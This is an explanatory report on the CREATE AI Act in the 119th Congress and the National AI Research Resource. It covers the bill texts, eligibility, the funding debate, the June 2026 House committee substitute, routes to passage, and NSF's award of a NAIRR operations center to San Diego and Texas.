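# The CREATE AI Act in the 119th Congress, 2025–2026

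## What the CREATE AI Act would establish, and who would pay for it

The Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would write the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) into federal law. The NAIRR is a shared pool of computing power, data, AI models, software and training for people who study or teach artificial intelligence outside the large technology companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, has led a trial version, the NAIRR pilot, since January 2024. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the current House version of the bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025.

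### Why universities want a shared resource

The argument for the NAIRR starts with cost. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and few universities can buy or rent that many. *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a fact sheet from Senator Heinrich's office on an earlier version of the bill, compares the tens of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Meta each spend on research and development every year with the $700 million that NSF received for AI research in fiscal year 2023. The comparison is loose because the companies' figure covers far more than AI, but the gap would remain even after a large correction. Obernolte made the same point in early 2025, warning that cutting-edge research was becoming so expensive that academic institutions "might not be able to do it anymore," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

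Congress took its first step in January 2021, when the National AI Initiative Act, part of that year's defense authorization act, provided for a task force to plan the resource. The task force's final report, issued on January 24, 2023, recommended that the government build the NAIRR. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NSF to start a pilot, and the agency launched it the following January. Axios (2024) reported that NSF planned to run it for two years. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The pilot had no statute of its own to replace the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed that it was still in effect, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025).

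Members of both parties had tried to enact the statute in the previous Congress, the 118th (2023–2024). Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the House bill in July 2023, and Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, led the Senate version. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee followed in September. Neither chamber held a floor vote. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors had to start over in 2025.

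### Authorization and appropriation

Congress pays for a program in two steps, and the argument over H.R. 2385 depends on the difference between them. An authorization is a law that creates a program or requires an agency to run it. It may state how much Congress may later spend, but it does not provide any money. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30.

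Another AI bill in the same Congress, the NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351), illustrates the difference between authorizing money and spending it. The bill would authorize $1.1 billion a year for NSF from 2027 through 2031. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that actual spending would reach $2.8 billion by 2031, assuming Congress appropriates the full amount every year. If Congress appropriated nothing, NSF would have the legal authority to award the bill's scholarships but no new money for them.

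A program can also run without an act of Congress that establishes it, as NSF's NAIRR pilot has for years. And a bill can authorize a program without specifying an amount of funding, as H.R. 2385 does.

### Who would run the NAIRR

The *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385) would require the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) within one year of the bill becoming law. The NAIRR's stated purposes are to spur AI innovation, improve access for researchers and students, build the country's research capacity, and support the testing and evaluation of AI systems.

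A steering subcommittee of federal agencies would set the NAIRR's direction. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would chair it and choose its members from an existing interagency committee on AI. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, review the budget, help define performance measures, check results against them at least once a year and publish an annual report. Any member agency could contribute its own computing time, data or money.

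A Program Management Office inside NSF, with at least three full-time employees, would handle daily oversight. It would delegate most of the practical work to an Operating Entity, a nongovernmental organization or consortium chosen through open competition. The Operating Entity would run the web portal, coordinate the companies and agencies that supply resources, hire technical and legal specialists, and train new users. The office would assess the Operating Entity's performance every year and replace it if the work was unsatisfactory.

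The draft is loosely written in places. Both the steering subcommittee and the NSF office help select the Operating Entity, but no clause specifies whose choice prevails if they disagree. The definition of the NAIRR cites a subsection, 5601(g), that does not exist in the bill. The 2023 version cited 5106(g), in the section of the earlier law that covers the task force, so someone probably transposed the digits. In June 2026 the House Science Committee replaced the whole text with a substitute and described the changes as conforming and technical.

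The NAIRR would have to offer four kinds of resources:

- **Computing:** machines on site and in commercial clouds, an open-source software environment, and a programming interface through which users can reach AI models.
- **Data:** repositories, curated datasets, and a commons where researchers share data, code and models. NSF would also explore ways to open federal statistical data to users.
- **Education:** training materials, technical support, and outreach to draw more people into science and engineering.
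- **Testbeds:** facilities where researchers can measure and compare AI systems, which NSF would arrange with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

All of this is a minimum, but it is "subject to the availability of appropriations," a condition that does not apply to the duty to establish the NAIRR within a year.

### One applicant's path

Dana Ruiz, a hypothetical applicant, is a computer science lecturer at a Nebraska college with 1,200 students. Ruiz wants to test whether freely available AI models give worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, but the college owns no computers that can run the larger models.

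Ruiz and the students who help with the project would qualify. The bill covers any researcher, educator or student in the United States who belongs to an eligible American organization, such as a college or university. Staff at nonprofit institutions would also qualify, as would employees of federal agencies and federally funded research centers who can show that their mission requires access. A small business is eligible only if it has already received funding from a federal agency, which is narrower than the sponsors' talk of opening AI to startups might suggest. A two-person AI company with no federal grant or contract would be excluded, as would an engineer at a large technology firm or an independent researcher. The directors of NSF and OSTP could add categories of eligible organizations later.

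No one may use the NAIRR if they work for, or have authority to act on behalf of, the government of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, whether or not their employer is otherwise eligible. The bill takes this list of countries from defense procurement law. The exclusion does not depend on nationality, so a Chinese citizen studying for a doctorate at an American university would not be excluded unless they had such a tie to the Chinese government.

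Ruiz would then apply through the portal. The Operating Entity would review the application for privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness, and could later audit the research on the same grounds. A "significant percentage" of each year's computing allotment must go to projects whose main focus is one of those concerns or another topic in the public interest, and these projects get priority consideration when demand exceeds supply. Ruiz's study of unsafe medical advice would qualify more easily than a project to speed up a chess program. The bill lets the people who run the program decide what counts as a "significant percentage."

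Everyone with access to the system would have to meet minimum security requirements in line with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a standard set of practices for managing digital risk. The program could add stricter tiers of requirements where the risks are greater. If Ruiz worked only with public models and made-up patient questions, the minimum would probably be enough, but using real medical records might well require more. The Operating Entity would also have to name one of its leaders to oversee compliance with a January 2021 presidential memorandum on research security.

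The bill would let the NAIRR charge fees, and the schedule may differ by type of user, so a college lecturer could pay less than a small company. The schedule must include a free tier, beyond which Ruiz might have to buy extra computing time at a price based on cost. The bill doesn't set the size of the free tier, which would depend on "appropriated funds and anticipated costs and demand." For someone at a college with no research budget, the NAIRR's value therefore depends heavily on what Congress appropriates.

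### Donations, and no stated sum

Most of H.R. 2385 repeats the 2023 House bill word for word. The most important changes concern money. A new section authorizes the NAIRR to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector." Personal property means movable things such as servers, as opposed to land and buildings. The U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) already provided for in-kind contributions from federal agencies "or other entities." The 2025 text adds express authority to take cash, and it lets the program keep the fees it charges. The one-sentence donations section doesn't require any company to give, and it sets no rules on what a donor may ask in return.

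The House bill also had no funding figure when Eshoo introduced it in 2023, as DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) explained. The House Science Committee added one in September 2024, when it adopted a substitute from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, that authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 through 2030, or nearly $2.6 billion in all. The Senate committee's version had no such figure. Senator Heinrich's office explained that NSF would pay for the NAIRR out of $1 billion a year that Congress had already authorized for the agency's AI work, with the actual money coming through annual appropriations. H.R. 2385, introduced in 2025, dropped the House committee's figure, the only one a committee had agreed on. Its sponsors offered donations as a way to need much less federal funding, whereas the Senate sponsors of 2023 had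 assumed regular federal funding from the start.

In smaller edits, the bill replaces the earlier aim of advancing "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI with one of spurring innovation and "cutting-edge research." It drops references to groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering, along with most mentions of civil rights and civil liberties. It keeps the priority for safety, privacy and ethics projects, from which Ruiz would benefit.

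The sponsors presented the funding change as an advantage. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) quoted their release, which promised that donated resources would achieve the NAIRR's impact "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure." Agencies and companies would contribute cloud computing, datasets, storage, models and teaching tools, most of which already exist. The sponsors emphasized this partly because the Trump administration and its Department of Government Efficiency were then cutting spending across the government. Obernolte had made the same argument before the bill was reintroduced, in an interview for FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*. He said colleagues had feared that taxpayers would have to fund the computing, but "that's not necessary," because industry was eager to donate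 most of the computing and data. The government would provide a framework for managing it.

The bill permits donations but does not rule out appropriations, and it ties both the list of resources and the free tier to appropriations. MeriTalk (2025) went beyond the bill's text when it reported that the NAIRR would run on donations instead of new federal funding.

The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments and industry laboratories, objected within days of the bill's reintroduction. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) called the reliance on private support and the absence of a funding level "concerning" at a time when NSF faced deep cuts to its budget and staff. If Congress passed the bill but appropriated nothing for it, NSF would have to take the money from its other work. The association thought donations were unlikely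 to make up the difference. It also questioned whether the field should want such a program without federal support. The association's members stand to gain from the NAIRR, so its objection is harder to dismiss as self-interested.

The bill's wording mostly supports the association's position. NSF could defend offering little computing and data by pointing to the clause about available appropriations. It would have a much harder time explaining a failure to set up the NAIRR, with an office, a contract for the Operating Entity and a working portal, because the bill requires this within one year without qualification. These have running costs that donated cloud credits would not cover. Cash gifts or user fees could cover them, but no one can plan a staff around gifts that may not come, and fees would fall on the people the NAIRR exists to help.

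No sponsor appears to have answered the association directly. Obernolte's earlier remarks to FedScoop were about who supplies the computing and data, not who pays the people who run the service. Obernolte has evidence that outside partners will supply computing and data. By April 2025 the pilot had 26 partners outside government, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, along with 14 federal agencies. The most relevant witness on paying staff is Sethuraman Panchanathan, who directed NSF when the pilot began. In May 2024, with company partnerships already in place, Panchanathan told FedScoop that NSF needed more funding to keep its efforts going, and estimated that it could operate the pilot projects for "a year, maybe more." Panchanathan said federal investment would let the project grow.

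## The bill's passage through the House and Senate

Obernolte and Beyer introduced H.R. 2385 on March 26, 2025, and it went the same day to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees NSF. Senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker introduced the Senate bill, S. 4441, on April 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House committee held the first vote on H.R. 2385 on June 25, 2026, 15 months after its introduction.

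### Sponsors and supporters

The House sponsors presented the NAIRR as a way to spread AI work beyond the largest companies. Obernolte said it would bring in students, universities, startups and small businesses. Beyer, who has pursued a master's degree focused on AI while serving in the House, argued that access to data and computing would make the country more competitive in trustworthy AI. FedScoop reported that supporters at the time included three trade associations (the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance and the Software & Information Industry Association) and an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation.

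The same four senators had sponsored the bill in the previous Congress. In spring 2025, a spokesperson for Young told FedScoop that the senators were still changing the text and gave no date for reintroducing it.

Each senator gave a different reason for the bill when they introduced it, according to *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Senator Todd Young. Young, an Indiana Republican, spoke of not ceding AI leadership to China. Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, tied the bill to President Trump's AI Action Plan and to research at universities in his state. Heinrich combined wider access with a duty to rein in AI's potential harms. Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to a few large companies shaping the future of AI research. These arguments are compatible, so a Republican can support the bill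 for Young's reasons without accepting Booker's.

Most of the House bill's cosponsors are nevertheless Democrats. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB2385*, lists 34 cosponsors, 26 of them Democrats and eight Republicans. The imbalance matters because the House's Republican majority decides which bills reach the floor. Support for the Senate bill is more evenly split. Young is its sponsor of record, although accounts of the bill often name Heinrich first. By the start of June 2026, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, had joined the original four senators, according to BillTrack50's *US S4441* (2026), bringing the total to three from each party.

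The Senate bill's endorsers are mostly from the technology industry. They include the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance, TechNet and the consulting company Cognizant, along with Indiana University and SeedAI, a nonprofit that promotes wider access to AI. Another endorser is the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Its director, Daniel Colson, said the NAIRR would help pay for alignment research, which tries to keep AI systems to their intended aims, and so help prevent a loss of control over them. The House committee's page, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists SeedAI, the Information Technology Industry Council and IEEE-USA, which represents American electrical and computer engineers. The Computing Research Association, which objected to the lack of funding in 2025, is on neither list.

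### A shorter Senate text

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) keeps the one-year deadline for NSF to establish the NAIRR and keeps a Program Management Office. The House bill as introduced placed that office within NSF without specifying where, while S. 4441 places it in the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds supercomputers and other shared computing for researchers. The NAIRR would be managed alongside experienced staff there, but it would probably also have to compete with their programs for the office's budget.

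Other agencies would lose their formal role in decisions under S. 4441, which provides for an advisory committee instead of a steering subcommittee under the White House science office. The committee would make recommendations about the whole cyberinfrastructure office, including the NAIRR. Agencies, state governments and private organizations could still contribute computing and data. The program office could assign operational work to one or more outside organizations "as needed," whereas the House bill requires a single Operating Entity.

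Neither the Senate bill nor the House bill specifies a funding amount. The Senate bill omits the House clause on cash donations but provides for in-kind contributions, such as computing time. It also lets the program office spend the fees it collects without a further appropriation. It bases the free tier on "available funds", while the House bill refers to appropriated funds, so a free tier under the Senate bill could draw on fee income. Neither the fees nor the in-kind contributions would cover salaries in the first year, before there are users to charge.

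The sponsors' announcements include goals that the bill's text omits. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich lists four goals in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, including testing AI systems and improving access for groups underrepresented in science. S. 4441 has two goals, to advance AI research and to develop the workforce's AI skills. Testbeds remain on its list of resources, but the bill does not contain the words "safe" or "trustworthy," which appear in both offices' summaries. It also no longer gives priority to safety, privacy and ethics projects. NSF could still favor the alignment research that Colson wants, but the bill would not require it to.

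### The committee vote of June 25, 2026

The House Science Committee considered ten AI bills in one session. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) led with another Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, which would put the federal AI standards center into law. The CREATE AI Act drew less attention, but the amendments changed it more than the committee's description of them as "conforming and technical" suggests.

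Obernolte offered the substitute text, and the committee adopted it by voice vote. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) makes technical corrections, including one to a cross-reference in the definition of the NAIRR, and rewrites the bill's central duty.

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to establish the NAIRR** | Within one year | Within one year | Only if NSF's director finds the pilot successful; no deadline |
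| **Place in NSF** | New program office, location left open | New program office in the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure | Under the director; no office named |
| **Role of other agencies** | Steering subcommittee approves the operating plan | May contribute resources | Existing interagency committee coordinates; agencies may contribute |
| **Outside operator** | Required | Optional, one or more | Optional, one |
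| **Cash donations clause** | Yes | No | No |
| **Authorized sum** | None | None | None |
| **Priority for safety and ethics projects** | Yes | No | No |

The condition in the first row is the most important change. The substitute does not define success, set a date for the finding or require the director to explain a refusal. A director who favors the program could make the finding the day after the bill became law, while one who opposes it or cannot find the money could legally leave the pilot as it is for years.

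This partly answers the objection that Congress would force NSF to run a program without paying for it. NSF would no longer have to take resources from its other work to meet a deadline. But researchers would lose the guarantee that made a statute more attractive than the pilot, which already runs at NSF's discretion. If the director did make the finding, the duty to establish the NAIRR would become binding, but the bill would still not specify any funding.

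Dropping the cash clause probably matters less, because NSF's founding law already gives the agency a general power to accept donated funds, and under the substitute, the director is to seek partners who will contribute resources in kind. But the change removes the bill's most explicit statement of the financing idea that its sponsors advertised in 2025.

Dana Ruiz, the hypothetical lecturer in Nebraska, would remain eligible under the substitute but would no longer get priority for a study of unsafe medical advice. The original bill excludes individuals who work for any of four foreign governments, including China's. The substitute instead provides that a qualifying institution "may not operate within a foreign country of concern," a category that covers the same four countries and any others the State Department adds. This would not affect a small Nebraska college, but a university with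 a branch campus in China could lose access for all its researchers, depending on how NSF reads "operate." The substitute also limits the staff who run the NAIRR to American citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, offered the only other amendment, which also passed by voice vote. The committee's summary describes it as ensuring that NAIRR resources are interoperable, or able to work together across different systems. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) only encourages interoperability. Obernolte's substitute directed NSF to write guidelines encouraging the software and other resources built to run the NAIRR to be open source. Foushee's amendment adds interoperability to those guidelines and extends them to resources "contributed to the NAIRR."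 NSF would thus encourage a company that donates a model or a dataset to make it open source, as far as practicable, but could not require this.

According to the House Science Committee's record of the session, no one offered an amendment to fund the NAIRR. Obernolte and Lofgren each offered and withdrew a funding amendment to H.R. 9363. Obernolte's would have increased the standards center's authorization to $100 million. Lofgren, who had won a funding figure for the NAIRR in 2024, proposed authorizing appropriations.

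The committee then approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none. Other bills that day drew as many as 35 votes, so at least six members who took part in the session did not vote on this one. The result still shows that Republicans on the committee were willing to support the revised bill, even though few House Republicans had cosponsored the original. It is weaker evidence of support for a funded NAIRR, which the revised bill did not provide.

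### Why the bill may need a larger one

The House can pass the bill on its own, although CRA predicted in 2025 that it would have to join a broader package to advance. House leaders can bring up a bill with little opposition under "suspension of the rules," which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. This can be fast. According to the tracking site LegiPlex, the Science Committee filed its report on another of its bills, H.R. 3679, on February 20, 2026, the House passed that bill by voice vote on February 23, and it reached the Senate Commerce Committee the next day.

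A minor bill is harder to pass in the Senate, where it moves quickly only if no senator objects. Otherwise it needs floor time, which leaders seldom give to a research program. Sponsors therefore try to attach their bill to a larger one that Congress has stronger reasons to pass. The law that required the NAIRR task force passed this way, as part of a defense authorization act.

Obernolte has made the case for the NAIRR in two broader AI proposals. The first is the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which he and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on April 27, 2026, two days before the CREATE AI Act was introduced in the Senate. The bill combines more than 20 proposals based on the recommendations of a House AI task force that the two led in the previous Congress. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Representative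 Ted Lieu, 2026), the announcement of the bill, promises wider access to "shared research resources" but does not name the NAIRR.

H.R. 8516 very probably contains a version of the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385). LegiScan lists the two bills as related, and the official record, GovInfo's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), shows that H.R. 8516 cites two provisions the CREATE AI Act also relies on: the list of adversary countries in defense procurement law and the law on applying for federal statistical data. The breadth of H.R. 8516 also makes it harder to pass, because it went to seven House committees, from Agriculture to Ways and Means, each with jurisdiction over part of the text.

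The second proposal is a discussion draft, which lawmakers release for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. The draft runs to 269 pages, Roll Call reported, and deals mainly with the safety of advanced models and with AI's effects on workers. Section 423 would establish the NAIRR.

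That section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) stays close to H.R. 2385 as introduced. It keeps the one-year deadline, the steering subcommittee, the program office and the clause on cash donations, and it also specifies no dollar amount. But it changes the eligibility rules so that researchers at any private organization less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees would qualify, even without an earlier federal grant. The two-person AI company that H.R. 2385 would exclude could apply. An older small business might not qualify, even if it had received federal money, unless an agency designated it as an emerging technology company or the directors of NSF and OSTP opened a category for it.

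Obernolte's draft also keeps a priority for projects on safety, security and other topics in the public interest, though it drops privacy and ethics from the list. It omits the phrase that made the NAIRR's computing, data and training "subject to the availability of appropriations," so NSF would have to offer all of them however much money Congress provided. That is stricter than the original bill, and much stricter than the substitute Obernolte brought to the committee three weeks later, which made the duty conditional.

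Including the NAIRR in this draft could seriously complicate its passage, because the draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing their own laws on the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea, and that a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Few of these objections concern computing time for universities, but as part of the draft, the NAIRR would depend on how Congress settled them.

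The ten bills of June 25 would make a less contentious group. All ten have cleared the House Science Committee with at most one vote against. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, called them a "bipartisan package" and promised to move them forward, according to the committee. The bills are legally separate, but House leaders could combine them.

The annual defense authorization bill is the other obvious vehicle, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. The House was debating the fiscal year 2027 version, H.R. 8800, in July 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). To become law this way, the NAIRR text would have to be in the final version that both chambers approve, but it could be added then even if neither chamber had included it at first.

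### The calendar

The House record for June 25 lists the bill as "ordered to be reported," meaning the committee had voted to send it to the full House. The committee still had to file a written report, normally with a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, before the bill could go on the House calendar. As of September 2, 2026, LegiScan listed the June vote as the latest action, with no report and no floor vote. It also listed no progress on H.R. 8516 since its introduction.

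The Senate bill was further behind. At the start of June, BillTrack50 showed only the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee, and in early September PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act* still listed it as "Introduced."

By then, the wider debate over AI had intensified but had produced little law. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The CREATE AI Act regulates no one, so Congress did not have to settle that debate before passing it. The bill could receive a stand-alone vote at any time, while including it in a broad AI package would do little to advance it as long as those packages were stalled.

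The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. To send the president a NAIRR bill before then, both chambers must pass identical text. The two committees' bills differ on whether NSF must create the NAIRR. If the chambers don't pass the same text in time, both bills expire, as their predecessors did. The sponsors could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the cosponsors and the 29–0 vote would not carry over.

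## The AI Action Plan and NSF's operations center

While Congress worked on the CREATE AI Act, the Trump administration built much of what the bill describes without needing a new law. NSF kept the pilot running after President Trump revoked the order that had called for it. In July 2025 the White House recommended a lasting version, and on September 1, 2026, NSF announced which universities would operate it.

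### How the pilot outlived Biden's order

Biden's October 2023 executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave NSF's director 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot consistent with the task force's recommendations. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024. A year later, on January 20, 2025, Trump returned to office and revoked the order and 77 other orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

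The revocation withdrew the instruction to NSF but did not order the agency to stop the pilot. NSF kept its legal powers, and it had built the pilot largely on computing programs it already funded. A review that Trump ordered at the same time was a greater danger to the pilot. The heads of two White House policy councils were to examine everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate. They evidently left the NAIRR alone, since the pilot held its first annual meeting in Arlington, Virginia, the following month, according to University of Arizona HPC's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025).

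The pilot also outlasted its planned two years. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. But *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) shows that NSF was still paying for an annual meeting that March, organized by Internet2, a nonprofit that runs networks for universities.

### What the AI Action Plan recommends

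The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its NAIRR recommendations are in the part on innovation, under the heading "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI." Developers release open models for anyone to download and modify. The plan calls these models essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often depend on access to a model's inner workings and training data. However, laboratories also need enough computing power to run them.

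Three of the five recommendations under that heading involve the NAIRR:

- NSF should work with leading technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the pilot.
- The government should lay the foundations for a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" that can reach more researchers and educators.
- NIST, OSTP and the pilot should work with industry to develop a financial market for computing power. Large cloud companies often require long contracts that few academics can afford. In a market like those for commodities, a laboratory could buy computing for immediate use or fix a price for a later date.

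The plan attaches no budget or deadline to these recommendations and does not ask Congress for a NAIRR law. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the whole plan as an executive-led strategy "with minimal reliance on Congress."

*Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told an audience Congress could legislate on the government's AI standards institute and give it "statutory cover" for long-term work. Zhang quoted no similar remark about the NAIRR.

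In January 2026 the House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios as the only witness. The committee's background memo for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), discusses the CREATE AI Act right after the plan's NAIRR recommendations and describes it as the bill that "would formally establish the NAIRR."

### NSF's search for an operator

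Brian Stone, who was leading NSF while it had no confirmed director, responded to the plan by promising the "next phase" of the NAIRR. On September 2, 2025, six weeks after the plan's release, NSF posted a call for proposals titled *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF 25-546). The call offered a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years to an organization that would set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center. Full proposals were due on February 4, 2026.

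NSF wanted one institution clearly in charge. Applicants could add leaders from at most one other institution, and the center's director had to spend more than half of their working time on the job. NSF chose a cooperative agreement for the award, a form of funding in which the agency stays closely involved in the work. An NSF spokesperson said the agency's normal appropriations would cover the award, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

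Under the call for proposals, the center may not use the money to carry out its own research projects, to buy or operate the computers on which researchers do their work, or to hold competitions to select and fund the resources that the NAIRR offers. It may run supporting hardware, such as servers for the portal. NSF also expects the center to begin with existing data repositories instead of building new ones.

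The award therefore pays for people, software and coordination. The computing must still come from companies, federal agencies and NSF's other programs.

### The award to San Diego and Texas

NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center at the University of California San Diego to lead the work, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin as its partner. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego center's announcement, reports that the agreement is for the full $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, the San Diego center's director, will also direct the NAIRR Operations Center. Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas center, served on the task force that recommended the NAIRR in 2023.

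NSF describes the new center as the NAIRR's "operational backbone." It will coordinate the organizations that supply computing, data, models and tools, connect those resources, run the national portal, and train and support users. It will also take over suitable functions from the separate teams that run the pilot. Users will be able to report problems through a forum that is independent of the center and has an elected chair and board.

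The call for proposals sets a timetable, which NSF and the center can revise:

| Time after the award | What the center must do |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Submit a detailed plan for its first two years |
| 6 months | Submit an updated plan for measuring results |
| 12 months | Replace the pilot's website, and propose how it will handle resource requests and user support |
| 24 months | Finish taking over pilot operations, and undergo an NSF performance review |

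If the schedule began with the announcement, the new portal is due around September 2027 and the review a year later. The review will influence how much support the center receives for its remaining years. NSF may renew the award for another five years.

The operations center will also work with three other NSF programs, which cover regional computing hubs, national data systems and improving existing scientific datasets. Much of the computing could come from the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national supercomputing project that the Texas center leads for NSF. Stanzione said it would provide the computing and data infrastructure that NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale."

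### What the pilot has achieved

Published counts of the pilot's users have roughly doubled since mid-2025, although they don't all measure the same thing. One count comes from *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress update NSF published after the pilot's second anniversary.

| Published | Reach since January 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators in 48 states, in the first 18 months | NSF |
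| September 2025 | Over 490 projects in 49 states and Washington, D.C. | FedScoop, from the pilot's website |
| 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico | NSF |
| September 1, 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 1, 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, in the first two and a half years | Bruch |

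The two figures from September 1, 2026, probably differ because San Diego's includes educators and NSF's covers only research projects. Both are counts of access and do not show how much computing each project received, how many applicants the pilot turned away or what the research found. NSF has asked the new center to develop better measures, and its suggestions include discoveries, patents, startups and papers at leading AI conferences.

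Companies supplied much of what these researchers used. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million worth of computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Together, those two pledges exceed the entire award for the Operations Center. Other contributions are much smaller, such as Anthropic's offer of access to its Claude model for 10 researchers on climate-related projects. NSF describes all of these as commitments made during the pilot, so the long-term NAIRR will probably need new ones.

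### The link to the Genesis Mission

Trump has also started a larger program for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, through the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, November 24, 2025). The Department of Energy runs the program and is to combine its supercomputers with scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories on a single platform, and apply them to a list of national challenges such as fusion energy and critical materials. The order does not mention NSF or the NAIRR.

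NSF itself linked the NAIRR pilot to the Genesis Mission when it joined the mission in mid-2026. Stone said that NSF's new Genesis initiatives, including $400 million for a network of automated laboratories, would build on its investments in the pilot. In a letter to researchers, *Unleashing a new age of AI-enabled scientific discovery through the Genesis Mission*, NSF invited proposals that support the mission and said that winning projects could apply for NAIRR resources. Ashley Atkins, the Operations Center's deputy director, called the center "specifically aligned" with Genesis because it gives the wider research community a path to computing, data and training. NSF's own announcement of the center's award does not mention Genesis.

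UIDP, a network of universities and companies that do research together, wrote that the NAIRR "increasingly appears to be used exclusively" to support the Genesis Mission. The evidence for "exclusively" is weak, since NSF's letter makes Genesis projects eligible for NAIRR resources without excluding anyone else, and the call for proposals describes a resource for AI research and education in general. But NSF could give Genesis projects priority without asking Congress. That might put Dana Ruiz, the hypothetical lecturer in Nebraska, at a disadvantage, because her study of medical advice in Spanish has little to do with fusion or critical minerals.

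### What the award supplies and what only a statute could

H.R. 2385 as introduced provides for a steering body of federal agencies, an NSF program office and an outside operator. NSF now has a version of each. Its program office is in the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, where the Senate bill would also put it. Its call for proposals lists the same main kinds of resources as the House bill: computing, data, education and testbeds. A statute would add little to this design, but it could change the NAIRR's legal position in four ways.

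NSF runs the NAIRR by choice. The House bill as introduced and the Senate bill would require the agency to establish it within a year. The text that the House committee approved in June 2026 would require this only if NSF's director found the pilot successful. NSF already described the NAIRR pilot as "a successful pilot" when it announced the call for proposals, so a willing director could easily make that finding.

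**Governance across agencies.** Partner agencies have seats on a steering committee, where they "can provide input," and NSF's program office "may include" their staff. NSF made these arrangements itself and can change them. A president could impose firmer rules by executive order, but a successor could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's. A statute could give partner agencies a lasting say. Of the CREATE AI Act's three current texts, only the House bill as introduced would let other agencies approve the operating plan.

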